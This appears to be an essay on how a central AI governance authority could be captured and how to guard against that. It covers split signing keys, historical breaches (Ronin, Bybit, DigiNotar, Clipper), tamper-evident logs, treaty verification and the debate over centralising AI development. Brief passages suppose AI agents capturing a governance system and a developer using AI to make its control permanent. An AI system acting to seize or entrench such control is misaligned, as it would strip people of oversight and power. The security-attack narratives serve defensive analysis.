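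In a simpler arrangement, each holder has a separate key and the machine counts valid signatures. This shows who approved a decision, which threshold signatures often hide. An authority would probably want that record, because anyone investigating a bad decision would need to know who signed it.

### Independence matters more than the number of keys

Suppose nine people hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of serving a captor, independently of the others. Under a 5-of-9 rule, misuse requires at least five corrupt holders. The probability of that is

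P = Σ C(9, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(9−i), for i = 5 to 9

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from nine. The result is about 0.09%, compared with 10% if one person held the power alone.

A single cause might also corrupt all nine parties. For example, the same government might appoint them, or the same flaw might affect all their devices. If the chance of this is 2%, the probability of misuse becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0009, or about 2.1%, more than 20 times as high. Raising the threshold to 7-of-9 reduces the chance of enough separate corruptions to about three in a million, but the total probability of misuse is still 2.0%.

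A stricter threshold also makes legitimate action harder. If each holder is unavailable 20% of the time, a 5-of-9 group is unable to act about 2% of the time, and a 7-of-9 group about 26% of the time. These inputs are invented, and real holders might be much more reliable. In this example, the higher threshold removes less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk and makes deadlock 13 times as likely.

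The authority would therefore gain more from choosing key holders with different employers, governments and equipment than from requiring extra signatures. It could also set the number of signatures required according to how much harm a mistake would do. Two holders might be enough to pause a training run for a day, while releasing weights, which nobody can undo, might need seven.

In an authority led by the United States and China, requiring only a set number of key holders to agree might let one country act alone, because it could supply most of the holders. A rule could instead require approval from three of the five holders chosen by each country. Neither country could then act alone, but either could block any action, as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues.

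### Nuclear weapons

The American military's two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon, and both people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all, and a launch normally also needs a command from a second centre.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Allied troops could then have a weapon on their base without being able to use it. Chip licences would similarly restrict the use of AI hardware in a country that the other members didn't fully trust.

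Whether a lock prevents misuse also depends on how people set it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the codes for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this.

The two-person rule does not restrain the president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Officers check that the order is authentic, but nobody has to agree with it. An AI authority would have the same gap if it required two engineers for every command but let the Director-General order both of them to sign.

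### The internet's root key

A closer civilian precedent is the protection of the system that converts internet names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. Anyone who stole that key could make forged addresses look authentic. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

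IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate a device. The officers may not be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary that runs the key, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root records. Seven other outsiders hold shares of a recovery key, and any five can unlock the backups. The 14 officers at the two sites come from 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that they usually meet four times a year to sign the working keys for the next three months.

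Three of seven is a low threshold. At the 10% corruption rate used above, at least three holders would be corrupt 2.6% of the time. But the officers also need the cooperation of ICANN's staff, who control the buildings and equipment. Making a quorum easy to assemble is also sensible, because a missed signing could make addresses fail for everyone whose computers check the signatures.

The officers have less control than the threshold suggests. Their keys open safe-deposit boxes that hold the activation cards, but the boxes stay in ICANN's buildings. The cards' PIN gives no protection, because IANA sets it to 11223344 for every card and publishes it. If the officers can't attend and time is running out, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows the operator to drill the boxes open, film itself doing so and sign without them.

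Some emergency procedure is necessary, and filming it makes secret misuse harder. A similar procedure at an AI authority would still be an obvious target, because someone trying to capture the authority could trigger it by keeping the key holders away. Both root key sites are in the United States and most of the officers are foreign, so the American government could keep most of them away by refusing visas. An AI authority could reduce this risk by putting its sites in different countries and letting the emergency procedure extend existing permissions but not grant new ones.

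ICANN replaced the root key on 11 October 2026. It had published the new key in January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, so computers had 21 months to start trusting it. ICANN had planned to change keys every three years, but the pandemic and new hardware delayed the change, and it signed with the old key for eight years. The change went as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The old key remains valid until ICANN revokes it, which is scheduled for 11 January 2027.

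An AI authority might not be able to wait that long if a thief had its key. Replacing the key could even be impossible on some chips. Ansari reports that the off-switch design stores the keys for checking licences in permanent memory. Unless the makers included spare keys, a thief who could sign licences would control those chips until their owners scrapped them.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that would still let investigators listen to calls. The administration planned to split each chip's key into two parts, each useless without the other, and give them to two separate escrow agents, who would release them only for a lawful wiretap.

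The agents were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Both answered to the president, so the split offered little protection against him. An American AI authority would have the same problem if two federal agencies held its keys, especially now that the president can dismiss the heads of regulators like the FTC at will. A court, a legislature or an allied government would be more independent.

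In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around Clipper's key escrow system. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed to identify the chip and decrypt the conversation. The receiving chip checked this field with a code with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake fields until one passed. The user could then make encrypted calls that the government couldn't read, even if both escrow agents did their jobs. Few people bought Clipper, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

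### Ronin and Bybit

Cryptocurrency firms have split keys to protect very large sums, and thieves have exposed weaknesses in how they did it. Ronin, a network that moved money in and out of the online game Axie Infinity, had nine validators (computers that check transactions), and any five could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them. In November 2021 the organisation behind a fifth let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission.

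Ronin officially required five of nine signatures to approve a withdrawal, but in March 2022 hackers obtained all five by breaching one company, Sky Mavis, and took about $620 million. Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight. An AI authority could easily make the same mistake if busy key holders delegated routine approvals to its staff, so it should regularly check who can actually use each key.

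On 21 February 2025, hackers stole a larger sum, about $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without needing to steal any signer's key. They compromised a developer's computer at Safe, whose website Bybit used to prepare transactions, and changed the site's code. The signers, including Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, saw what looked like a routine transfer, but they were signing an instruction that gave the hackers control of the wallet. Their signing devices displayed technical data that could have revealed the change, but it was hard for a person to interpret.

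The FBI attributed both thefts to North Korea, and a central AI authority would have to expect attackers at least as capable. Bybit's signers had separate keys but all trusted the same website, which became a common cause of failure like the one in the probability example.

The signing procedure in *Governable AI* has a similar weak point. A program on the signing terminal calculates a short fingerprint of the new rules and sends only that to the signer's hardware key. A hacker who controlled the terminal could display one set of rules and submit the fingerprint of another. Key holders could guard against this by calculating the fingerprint on computers from different suppliers and comparing the results before signing.

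Even a screen that accurately shows signers what they are approving doesn't help if they can't understand it, as with a new AI reviewer's weights. At best, they could confirm that the weights match the ones independent auditors tested.

### What split keys can't stop

Split keys offer no protection once enough holders agree to misuse a power. The machine can't distinguish a corrupt approval from an honest one, so if the American and Chinese holders made a deal, their signatures would still be valid.

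A government can coerce key holders who live in its territory by threatening them or passing a law that orders them to sign. Holders in different countries are harder to coerce together, although they might have families or businesses in a country that wants their help. Keeping their names secret would hinder a foreign intelligence service, but it would also make it harder for the public to notice if they all had ties to one company.

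Split keys also cannot protect copies outside the system. If five of nine key holders must approve the release of an authority's stored copy of a model, a thief can still steal the developer's original. Even if only one developer is approved, it has to run the model on a computer, and an engineer who can read that computer's memory may be able to copy the weights without the key holders' approval. Split keys are therefore most useful where the authority holds few copies and the protected machine is the only way to exercise the power.

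A compulsory delay would help against deception and coercion. If approval to release weights took effect only after 48 hours, a key holder who had been tricked or threatened would have time to object, and other officials could check the signed instruction against what the holders thought they had approved. But someone would have to monitor approvals during the delay. Ronin's operators discovered their loss six days after the theft, when a customer couldn't withdraw money.

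## How could outsiders tell that the authority had been captured?

A captured authority could keep issuing normal-looking licences and reports, and its managers would control most of the evidence against them. Internet security companies faced a similar problem in 2011, after an intruder took over a Dutch company's power to vouch for websites.

### DigiNotar's forged certificates

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that browsers relied on to confirm that a website was genuine. It signed certificates, digital files that tie a website's name to its encryption key. Anyone with a forged certificate for Google who can also redirect internet traffic can pose as Google and read users' email.

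The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and forged the first certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report for the Dutch government. Investigators eventually identified 531 forged certificates. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) lists the names on them, which include Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Israel's Mossad.

DigiNotar had an automatic check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the check was out of order until 19 July. Once it worked again, staff found and cancelled many of the forgeries, and thought they had contained the attack. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

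The staff had missed a certificate for Google. Prins found that it was absent from the system's records. An attacker used the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum that his Chrome browser had blocked the site. Google had built an extra check of its own certificates into Chrome, so the discovery didn't depend on DigiNotar's honesty or competence. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and the company was bankrupt by the end of the month.

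DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Investigators therefore couldn't conclude that nothing had happened just because the logs showed nothing suspicious. The director of an AI authority could tamper with evidence in the same way if the authority kept the only copy of its records.

### A log that nobody can quietly edit

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system whose specification they published in 2013. Certificate authorities enter each certificate in public logs, where a website's owner can look for forgeries. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without evidence of logging, so an authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs.

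The logs rely on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short number, or fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint. Suppose an AI authority logs four decisions, with these invented fingerprints:

1. Licence granted to company A: 12
2. Licence refused to company B: 47
3. Inspection of company C: 85
4. Shutdown order to company D: 31

A computer combines the fingerprints in pairs. In this toy version, it adds three times the left number to seven times the right one and keeps the last two digits. Entries 1 and 2 give 36 + 329 = 365, which leaves 65. Entries 3 and 4 give 255 + 217 = 472, which leaves 72. Combining 65 and 72 gives 195 + 504 = 699, which leaves 99. This structure is called a hash tree, and the authority signs and publishes its final number, 99, which is called the root.

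Company B can now check that the log includes its refusal. It calculates 47 from its own copy of the decision and asks the authority for two numbers, 12 and 72. It combines 12 with 47 to get 65, and 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the published root. B doesn't need to see the other decisions. In a log with a million entries, it would need only about 20 numbers from the authority.

Outsiders can also check that nobody has removed or changed earlier entries. If the log held only its first two entries on Monday, its root that day was 65. On Tuesday the root is 99, and the authority supplies the number 72. Anyone who kept Monday's root can combine 65 with 72 to get 99, which shows that Tuesday's log still contains Monday's entries unchanged. If an official had replaced B's refusal with a document whose fingerprint was 58, the first pair would give 42 instead of 65, and Tuesday's root would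 be 30. With this toy rule, the official could calculate a false number to hide the change, but nobody knows how to do that with the hash functions used in practice.

The authority could still show one root to B and another to everyone else. To detect this, member states, developers and newspapers would have to keep and compare the roots they received. Somebody must also read the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority issued 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet address run by the American company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders told it.

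### What an AI authority could log

| Decision | What the authority would enter | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or exemption | The holder, the computing limit, the rule and the officials who signed | A private promise of lenient treatment |
| Refusal | The rule, and the dates of the application and the decision | A company that staff talked out of applying |
| Inspection | A fingerprint of the chosen site beforehand; its name and the result afterwards | An inspection that nobody ordered |
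| Shutdown order | The target, the grounds and the expiry date | A threat that made a company stop "voluntarily" |

Some entries would contain trade secrets. For these, the authority could add a random number to the file and log only the file's fingerprint. The random number would prevent anyone from identifying the contents by testing guesses. A judge who later saw the file could confirm that no official had rewritten it.

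The authority can't prove that it has logged everything, but other people can make it harder to leave things out. Data centres could ignore any shutdown order that lacked proof of logging, just as Chrome rejects unlogged website certificates. Applicants could enter their own applications in the log, so that anyone could see how long the authority had left each one unanswered.

Even with a complete log of decisions, outsiders couldn't tell why officials made them. If the authority refused ten companies from one country and cited poor security each time, the entries would look the same whether the reason was true or a pretext. To find out, outsiders would need evidence about the companies that didn't come from the authority.

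### Evidence from outside the authority

Research on verifying AI treaties is mostly about catching states that cheat. The same methods could expose a dishonest authority, because a government with its own evidence can check the authority's findings against it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, one to copy samples of the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like the chips' power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers similar ground but estimates how much states could verify now and after five years of serious effort.

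| Method | Readiness, as of the reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could begin immediately (Scher and Thiergart) | Needs access to the buildings |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Need little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
| Sensors and network taps outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) | Analysts have to infer what the chip is doing |
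| Security features in existing chips | Already on some leading chips (Harack and colleagues) | States can probably hack them |
| Detailed rules on data-centre computing | Not verifiable in 2025, but verifiable after five years' effort (Harack and colleagues) | Needs new equipment and political will |

The estimate of several months for external devices looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues point out that precise monitoring might need a device for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions, and that researchers don't yet know how to interpret all the readings. Replacing insecure chips would be even harder, since four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An authority created soon would therefore depend on human sources and physical inspections.

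National intelligence agencies would be an important check, as they already are for the IAEA. Baker and colleagues suggest that a small country without good intelligence could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States, though this would fail if the two had made a deal.

A disagreement between an authority and an intelligence agency also doesn't show which of them is wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British leaders insisted that Iraq possessed banned weapons, while UN inspectors reported finding none. American search teams found no stockpiles after the war, so the inspectors' doubts were justified.

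Inspection teams drawn from different countries would give governments their own evidence. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentina's nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazil's. The IAEA also inspects both countries. In an AI authority, each inspector could keep a separate record and report any disagreement to every member state, so that a director couldn't hide it. However, inspectors who were spies would also have more information to pass to their governments.

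Governments can check some things without learning much about a laboratory's work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables to check this arrangement, but they wouldn't need access to the laboratory's code.

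Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement based on fingerprints like those in the log. A developer's data centre would publish fingerprints of its code and data as it worked. Later, the developer would submit the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected and continued to monitor. Computers there would check that the originals matched the fingerprints, run each side's tests, report the results and delete the data. If the authority had approved a model that failed these tests, the member states would find out without seeing the model.

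If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, a person could examine the material and report only a yes or no, but they would still remember what they had seen. Harack and colleagues consider banning such people from working for any state or major AI company for some years, or even isolating them for years, which they think would be unworkable in most cases. The neutral data centre also needs stronger security than anyone has publicly shown how to build. If that security proves impossible to build, several of their proposals fail.

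Whistleblowing may become less reliable as AI replaces staff who could speak up. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might have reported a violation.

### Signs of capture

Journalists, legislators and smaller member states will often have to judge from less direct evidence:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to distinguish them |
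|---|---|---|
| Refusals follow the applicant's nationality or political party | Those applicants have weaker security or riskier models | A second review of the files with names removed |
| Exemptions come without reasons | The reasons would reveal a trade secret or a dangerous method | A judge's review of the confidential reasons |
| The director dismisses auditors, such as those who check the AI reviewers for secret loyalties | Their work was poor or their contract had ended | Private interviews with them, and a look at who replaced them |
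| The authority publishes less | Its work has become more sensitive, or it has lost staff | Whether reports on every company have declined equally |
| Inspectors rarely visit one company | Earlier visits found it to be low-risk | A few inspections at sites chosen by lottery |

None of these signs means much alone. Suppose an observer starts with a 5% suspicion that someone has captured the authority, and each sign is three times as likely in a captured authority as in an honest one. One sign raises the probability to about 14%, and three independent signs raise it to 59%. But three signs with the same cause are little more evidence than one. For example, a single budget cut could lead an honest authority to publish less, end an audit contract and inspect fewer sites.

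The authority's founders could make capture easier for outsiders to detect by setting in advance when each report is due and who may dismiss an auditor.

An insider who passes files to a rival may leave none of these signs. To detect such leaks, developers could put a different harmless error in each copy of a file they submit. If an error turned up in a competitor's work, the developer would know which copy had leaked.

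### Testing licence decisions

If an authority decided only 30 applications a year, even a large gap in approval rates could be due to chance. Suppose it approved 13 of 15 applications from companies in its leading member states and 8 of 15 from companies elsewhere. It would have refused 9 applications, only 2 of them from the leading states.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often this would happen if the 9 refusals fell on the 30 applicants at random. The probability that 2 or fewer would fall on the leading states' companies is

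P = [C(15,0) × C(15,9) + C(15,1) × C(15,8) + C(15,2) × C(15,7)] ÷ C(30,9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k applicants from n. The result is 777,205 ÷ 14,307,150, or about 5.4%. Approval rates of 87% and 53% would therefore narrowly miss the usual 5% standard, even in a test that looks for bias in only one direction. A lower probability wouldn't prove favouritism either, because the leading states' companies might have submitted better applications.

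Outsiders could also find false signs of capture by trying many comparisons. If they tested 20 unrelated groupings of applicants, such as by party, nationality or investor, an honest authority would have a 64% chance of failing at least one test at the 5% level. Outsiders should announce which comparison they will make before they see the decisions.

A second review with names removed would need fewer cases, because it compares two judgements of the same application. Suppose another panel reviews every file and disagrees with the authority on one in five. Forty files, or about 16 months' work, would produce eight disagreements. If the authority had been more lenient to the leading states' companies, or harsher to the others, in all eight, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 256, or 0.4%. However, an experienced reviewer might recognise a leading developer's model without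 seeing its name.

Investigators can also create their own test cases. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office reported that its staff had invented a company and obtained a licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. An AI authority's auditors could ask a cooperating company to hide a small cluster of chips and see whether inspectors reported it. A single failure would suggest carelessness, but capture would be a much more likely explanation if inspectors regularly found the clusters at some companies and missed equally well-hidden ones at a favoured company.

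## Is the risk of capture a reason not to create a central authority?

Outsiders might need years to show that a central authority had been captured, and the captor could use its powers many times before then. Some writers conclude that nobody should create one. Others think that leaving AI to companies and rival governments would concentrate power even more, or lead to a catastrophe that no later reform could repair.

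### The case for keeping power dispersed

The worst outcome critics fear is a permanent worldwide tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a book chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for creating it. He wrote that people who want countries to unite against such dangers should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat".

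Caplan's reasoning depends on how totalitarian governments end. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he argues that they last only if they solve the problem of succession. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which may weaken their loyalty, or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it wouldn't face this dilemma. Its subjects would also have nowhere else to go, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out.

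An AI authority with control over chips and training runs would be much less powerful than a world government. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and considers several of the necessary steps unlikely. Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. His 5% estimate, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about one chance in 20,000 each year. The estimate also covers futures both with and without an AI authority, so it can't show how much danger an authority would add.

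Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, addresses AI licensing more directly. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so a regulator who wants to prevent all misuse has to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the developer still have the full model, and if AI becomes extremely powerful, this gives them an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Ambitious people will then try to steal the model, or get jobs at the company or in the department that decides who may have access. Howard thinks a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and that society might be unable to undo the arrangement.

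He also expects surveillance to spread to ordinary computers, because people can pool their home graphics cards to train a model. Scher and colleagues concede that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given result, and at that rate a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. They think monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, so they would restrict research instead. An effective authority may therefore have to control either what scientists study or what people do at home, and both powers would be useful to anyone who captured it.

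Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it. Users who caused harm would be liable, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He would secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, and let many people study powerful models so they could find and counter threats.

His argument is weakest where he says that developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. Developers use their own models before release, and someone who steals a model won't obey rules about its use. Liability also works poorly against a disaster so large that nobody could pay the damages or nobody would survive to sue.

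In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan draw a similar lesson from history, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that superintelligence is an approaching emergency. They argue that restricting AI to a few developers would reduce competition and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means preparing many institutions to withstand accidents and attacks. If they are right about the pace of change, a central authority would prevent fewer catastrophes than its supporters think and would still be open to capture.

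Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger from AI more seriously. His essay *My techno-optimism*, a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023), argues that AI deserves unusual caution, but criticises both optimists and pessimists for plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained). Buterin proposes "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration, in which society speeds up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them, such as better vaccines and more secure software.

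Even Buterin has considered a central power as a last resort. In January 2025 he suggested that large-scale AI chips might run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could pause all large-scale AI computing but couldn't single out one company. However, any one of the three could stop all of it by refusing to sign. In a later essay he proposed making the spread of technology mandatory, according to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. Someone would have to enforce that rule against the largest companies, which would give those companies a strong incentive to capture the enforcer.

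Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues against a future in which only the government and a few laboratories have advanced AI. But it also raises the concern that power may become concentrated by default. If so, refusing to create a central authority wouldn't be enough to keep power dispersed.

### The case for an authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for stronger central control in a 2019 paper on his "vulnerable world hypothesis". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the paper, explains his metaphor of inventing technologies as drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial or at least survivable, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost nobody wanted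 to use one, a few people would.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In a passage quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, he identifies two gaps that leave the world exposed. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world can't reliably solve the gravest problems of international coordination when each state has an interest in defecting. General protection would require much stronger policing and global governance to close both gaps.

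Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as a reason for global surveillance, but not as a complete case for it. He says the strength of that reason depends roughly on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*. He also warns that building the machinery of a totalitarian state is risky even if the builders don't intend to use it. So he agrees with his critics about the danger of capture, and differs from them mostly in how much weight he gives to the danger of having no such controls.

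Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the risk of permanent tyranny is far greater without their treaty. They expect that, without one, a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until suitable institutions existed. Scher and colleagues suggest that joint control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency could limit abuse in the meantime.

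This reply is strong if superintelligence is close. Whoever captured a body that had halted AI development would control inspectors and permits, but would not have a superintelligence to enforce their will. The reply is much weaker under Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, because no small group would soon gain such power even without a halt.

A company might also struggle to keep control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a private developer less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government, because the company's government has far more force and could step in. But power would then pass to that government's leaders, and few people who already fear capture by a faction would find this reassuring.

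The treaty would also have to end somehow. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the members created one, they would again face the danger of capture, this time with the most capable AI inside the project.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs these dangers against each other. It suggests that ending the race between Western companies may bring only a modest benefit, because regulation could restrain the race anyway and competition gives companies reasons to expose each other's faults. The effect on China is unclear. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, but China might respond by merging its own projects.

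The merged project would lose the safeguards that rivals provide. It would also work more closely with the US government, which could leave both less independent. Market mechanisms and formal checks could reduce these dangers, but the project would follow them only as a matter of policy, whereas a company facing competitors has to offer good products to survive. Forethought says it has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

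Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful overall. It is very uncertain about this, but says that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. Its guess depends partly on its belief that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%, and it says it hasn't modelled the trade-off. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour centralising.

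Keeping AI development dispersed doesn't remove the need for central controls. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a future in which general intelligence emerges from many specialised AI agents that trade with one another. Tomašev and colleagues propose governing this market with a central register of agents' identities, automatic pauses when activity becomes dangerous, and deposits that agents lose if they misbehave. Whoever ran this system could expel a competitor's agents by revoking their identities, or freeze their assets. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their framework needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the AI agents themselves could capture it and use it as a weapon. They call for ways to keep the governors "accountable and incorruptible" but don't say how to achieve this.

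Even a fairly decentralised system would have something worth capturing, so the choice is usually how much central power to create and who could take it back.

### Comparing the risks

An authority is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected harm than its capture would cause:

fall in yearly catastrophe risk × loss from catastrophe > yearly risk of capture × loss from capture

The authority would also have to justify its other drawbacks, such as delaying useful AI. The risk of capture should be counted as the risk of abuse that the authority creates minus the risk of abuse that it prevents elsewhere. Scher and colleagues in effect claim that this difference is negative, because they expect their treaty to prevent a worse concentration of power than it would create.

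Suppose a central authority would halve the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe but have a 1% chance of being captured each year. If the chance of catastrophe over the next 50 years is 10% without the authority, or about 0.21% a year, the authority is worthwhile only if capture would be less than about a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% instead, the authority is worthwhile even if capture would be two-thirds as bad. Two people who agree about the risk of capture could therefore disagree about whether to create the authority because they estimate the risk of catastrophe differently.

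Small yearly risks add up. If the risk q stays the same each year, the chance of at least one capture in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

A 1% yearly risk of capture becomes about 39% over 50 years, and a 0.5% risk becomes about 22%. The risk of catastrophe accumulates in the same way, so these totals alone are not an argument against an authority. But founders who want the authority to last for decades should expect to deal with capture at some point.

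What happens after capture matters more than the yearly figure. The table compares authorities whose members can never regain control with ones whose members regain it after three years:

| Yearly risk of capture | Members regain control | Chance of capture within 50 years | Average years under a captor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Never | 22% | 5.9 |
| 1% | Never | 39% | 10.9 |
| 1% | After three years | 39% | 1.4 |
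| 4% | After three years | 87% | 5.5 |

Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% reduces the average time under a captor by slightly less than half, while making capture reversible reduces it by almost nine-tenths. An authority with a 4% yearly risk of reversible capture would, on average, spend slightly less time under a captor than one with a 0.5% risk of permanent capture, and a permanent captor would still be in charge at the end of the 50 years. But some damage, such as the theft of model weights, would outlast even a short capture.

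Extinction is also irreversible, and this is the best argument for accepting some risk of capture. The argument is strongest for an agency that members could defund, reform or leave, and much weaker for a single approved developer, which might use its AI to make its control permanent. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved quickly enough, because the project might be able to disarm its opponents and stop others from building competing systems. The risk of capture is therefore a much stronger reason to reject a single developer than to reject a body that only inspects and licenses.

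Nobody has measured any of the quantities in this comparison. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion about the danger, not how much an authority would reduce it. No global AI authority has existed, so there is no record of how often one is captured. Older institutions have been captured, but the evidence from them doesn't provide a yearly rate that would apply to an AI body. Critics and supporters can both get the answer they want by choosing the inputs, so the comparison is more useful for finding where they disagree than for settling the matter.

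### Weaker, divided and temporary authorities

Several proposals try to get some of the benefits of central control with less danger. Some reduce the risk of capture but often move part of it to companies or powerful states.

Narrow powers make an authority less valuable to anyone who captures it. A body that could count chips and publish inspection results, but couldn't license models or hold copies of them, would have no permits to sell and few secrets to steal. But companies would keep the decisions that a licensing authority would make. If inspectors found a dangerous model, they could warn the public, but the developer could continue unless a government stepped in. Narrow powers therefore work best where national governments can still restrain their own developers.

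Forethought describes some arrangements between a full merger and ordinary competition. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, many companies could develop AI but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Sharing models would give the public more access and the project less power, though the project's staff would still see each new model first. The approval rule would preserve competition, but it would also create the kind of licensing board that Howard fears.

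Forethought also suggests limiting how far ahead any developer can get. The leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. Effective computation counts better methods as well as more chips. Rivals could then audit the leader's systems more competently, and a captor would gain less from controlling one company. But a regulator would have to enforce the sales, and each one would create more copies of the weights that spies could steal.

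Overlapping regulators can make capture harder, depending on how their decisions combine. Suppose a captor has an independent 10% chance of controlling each of three regulators. If a model needs approval from all three, the captor has a 0.1% chance of being able to push a dangerous model through, but about a 27% chance of being able to block a rival. If a developer needs only one approval, these figures swap. Under majority rule, both chances would be 2.8%.

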